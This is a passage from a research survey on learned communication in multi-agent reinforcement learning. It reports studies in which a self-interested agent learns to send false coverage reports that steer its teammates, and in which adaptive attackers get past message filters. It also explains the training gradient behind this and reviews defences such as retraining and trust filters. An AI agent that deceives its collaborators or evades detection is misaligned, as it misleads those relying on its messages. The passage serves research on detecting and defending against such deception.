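Training is another obstacle, because each communication critic needs data from every agent. Rival companies would have to give one another, or a trusted third party, the same private data that their agents might later withhold. A single developer who trains all the agents in a simulator wouldn't have this problem. Using IC3Net instead wouldn't solve it for rival companies, because IC3Net's agents share network weights. Yoshida and Taniguchi's agents train separately and exchange only messages, so their method would be easier for independent owners to adopt.

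### False messages and defences

Agents with learned messages can also send false information. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. In one task, six agents earned rewards for visiting new cells. When the self-interested agent could communicate, it averaged 103.7 and its teammates averaged 45.6. When it couldn't, it averaged 45.5 and they averaged 58.6. Decoded messages showed that the cooperative agents reported their own coverage truthfully, while the self-interested agent reported its coverage falsely.

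Nobody had programmed the agent to deceive. Its training rule explains why it did so when IC3Net's prey only fell silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok's gradient for the self-interested agent $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j)\, A_n\right],$$

where $A_n$ is that agent's own advantage. The sum includes the other agents' actions, so the agent learns messages that make them act in its favour. In IC3Net, as far as its description shows, the gradient that reaches a message through a receiver's action uses the receiver's reward instead. The sender's own reward can teach it to withhold a message, but not directly to make it misleading.

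False messages gave no advantage when the agents worked in separate areas and had nothing to compete for. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the cooperative agents continue learning, those agents' average recovered to 60.8 and the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9. Retraining can be an effective defence if receivers learn from the task reward, although the self-interested agent might adapt again.

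Other defences try to detect and repair false messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, found that false messages cut a CommNet team's return by 40% and 33% in two versions of a hunting task. A learned filter restored most of the loss, but returns fell again by about 30% and 20% when the attacker adapted to it. Training the filter against several attackers made it more robust, but this training used labels marking which messages were false, and the landmark tasks don't provide such labels. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, reported that learned communication remains vulnerable, though altered messages generally did more damage to agents sharing full observations than to agents using RIAL.

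A filter can also reject honest messages. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), the defence wrongly classified agents as untrustworthy more often than it wrongly classified them as trustworthy. In the landmark task, rejecting the gifted agent's message by mistake would leave the other agents with only false positions.
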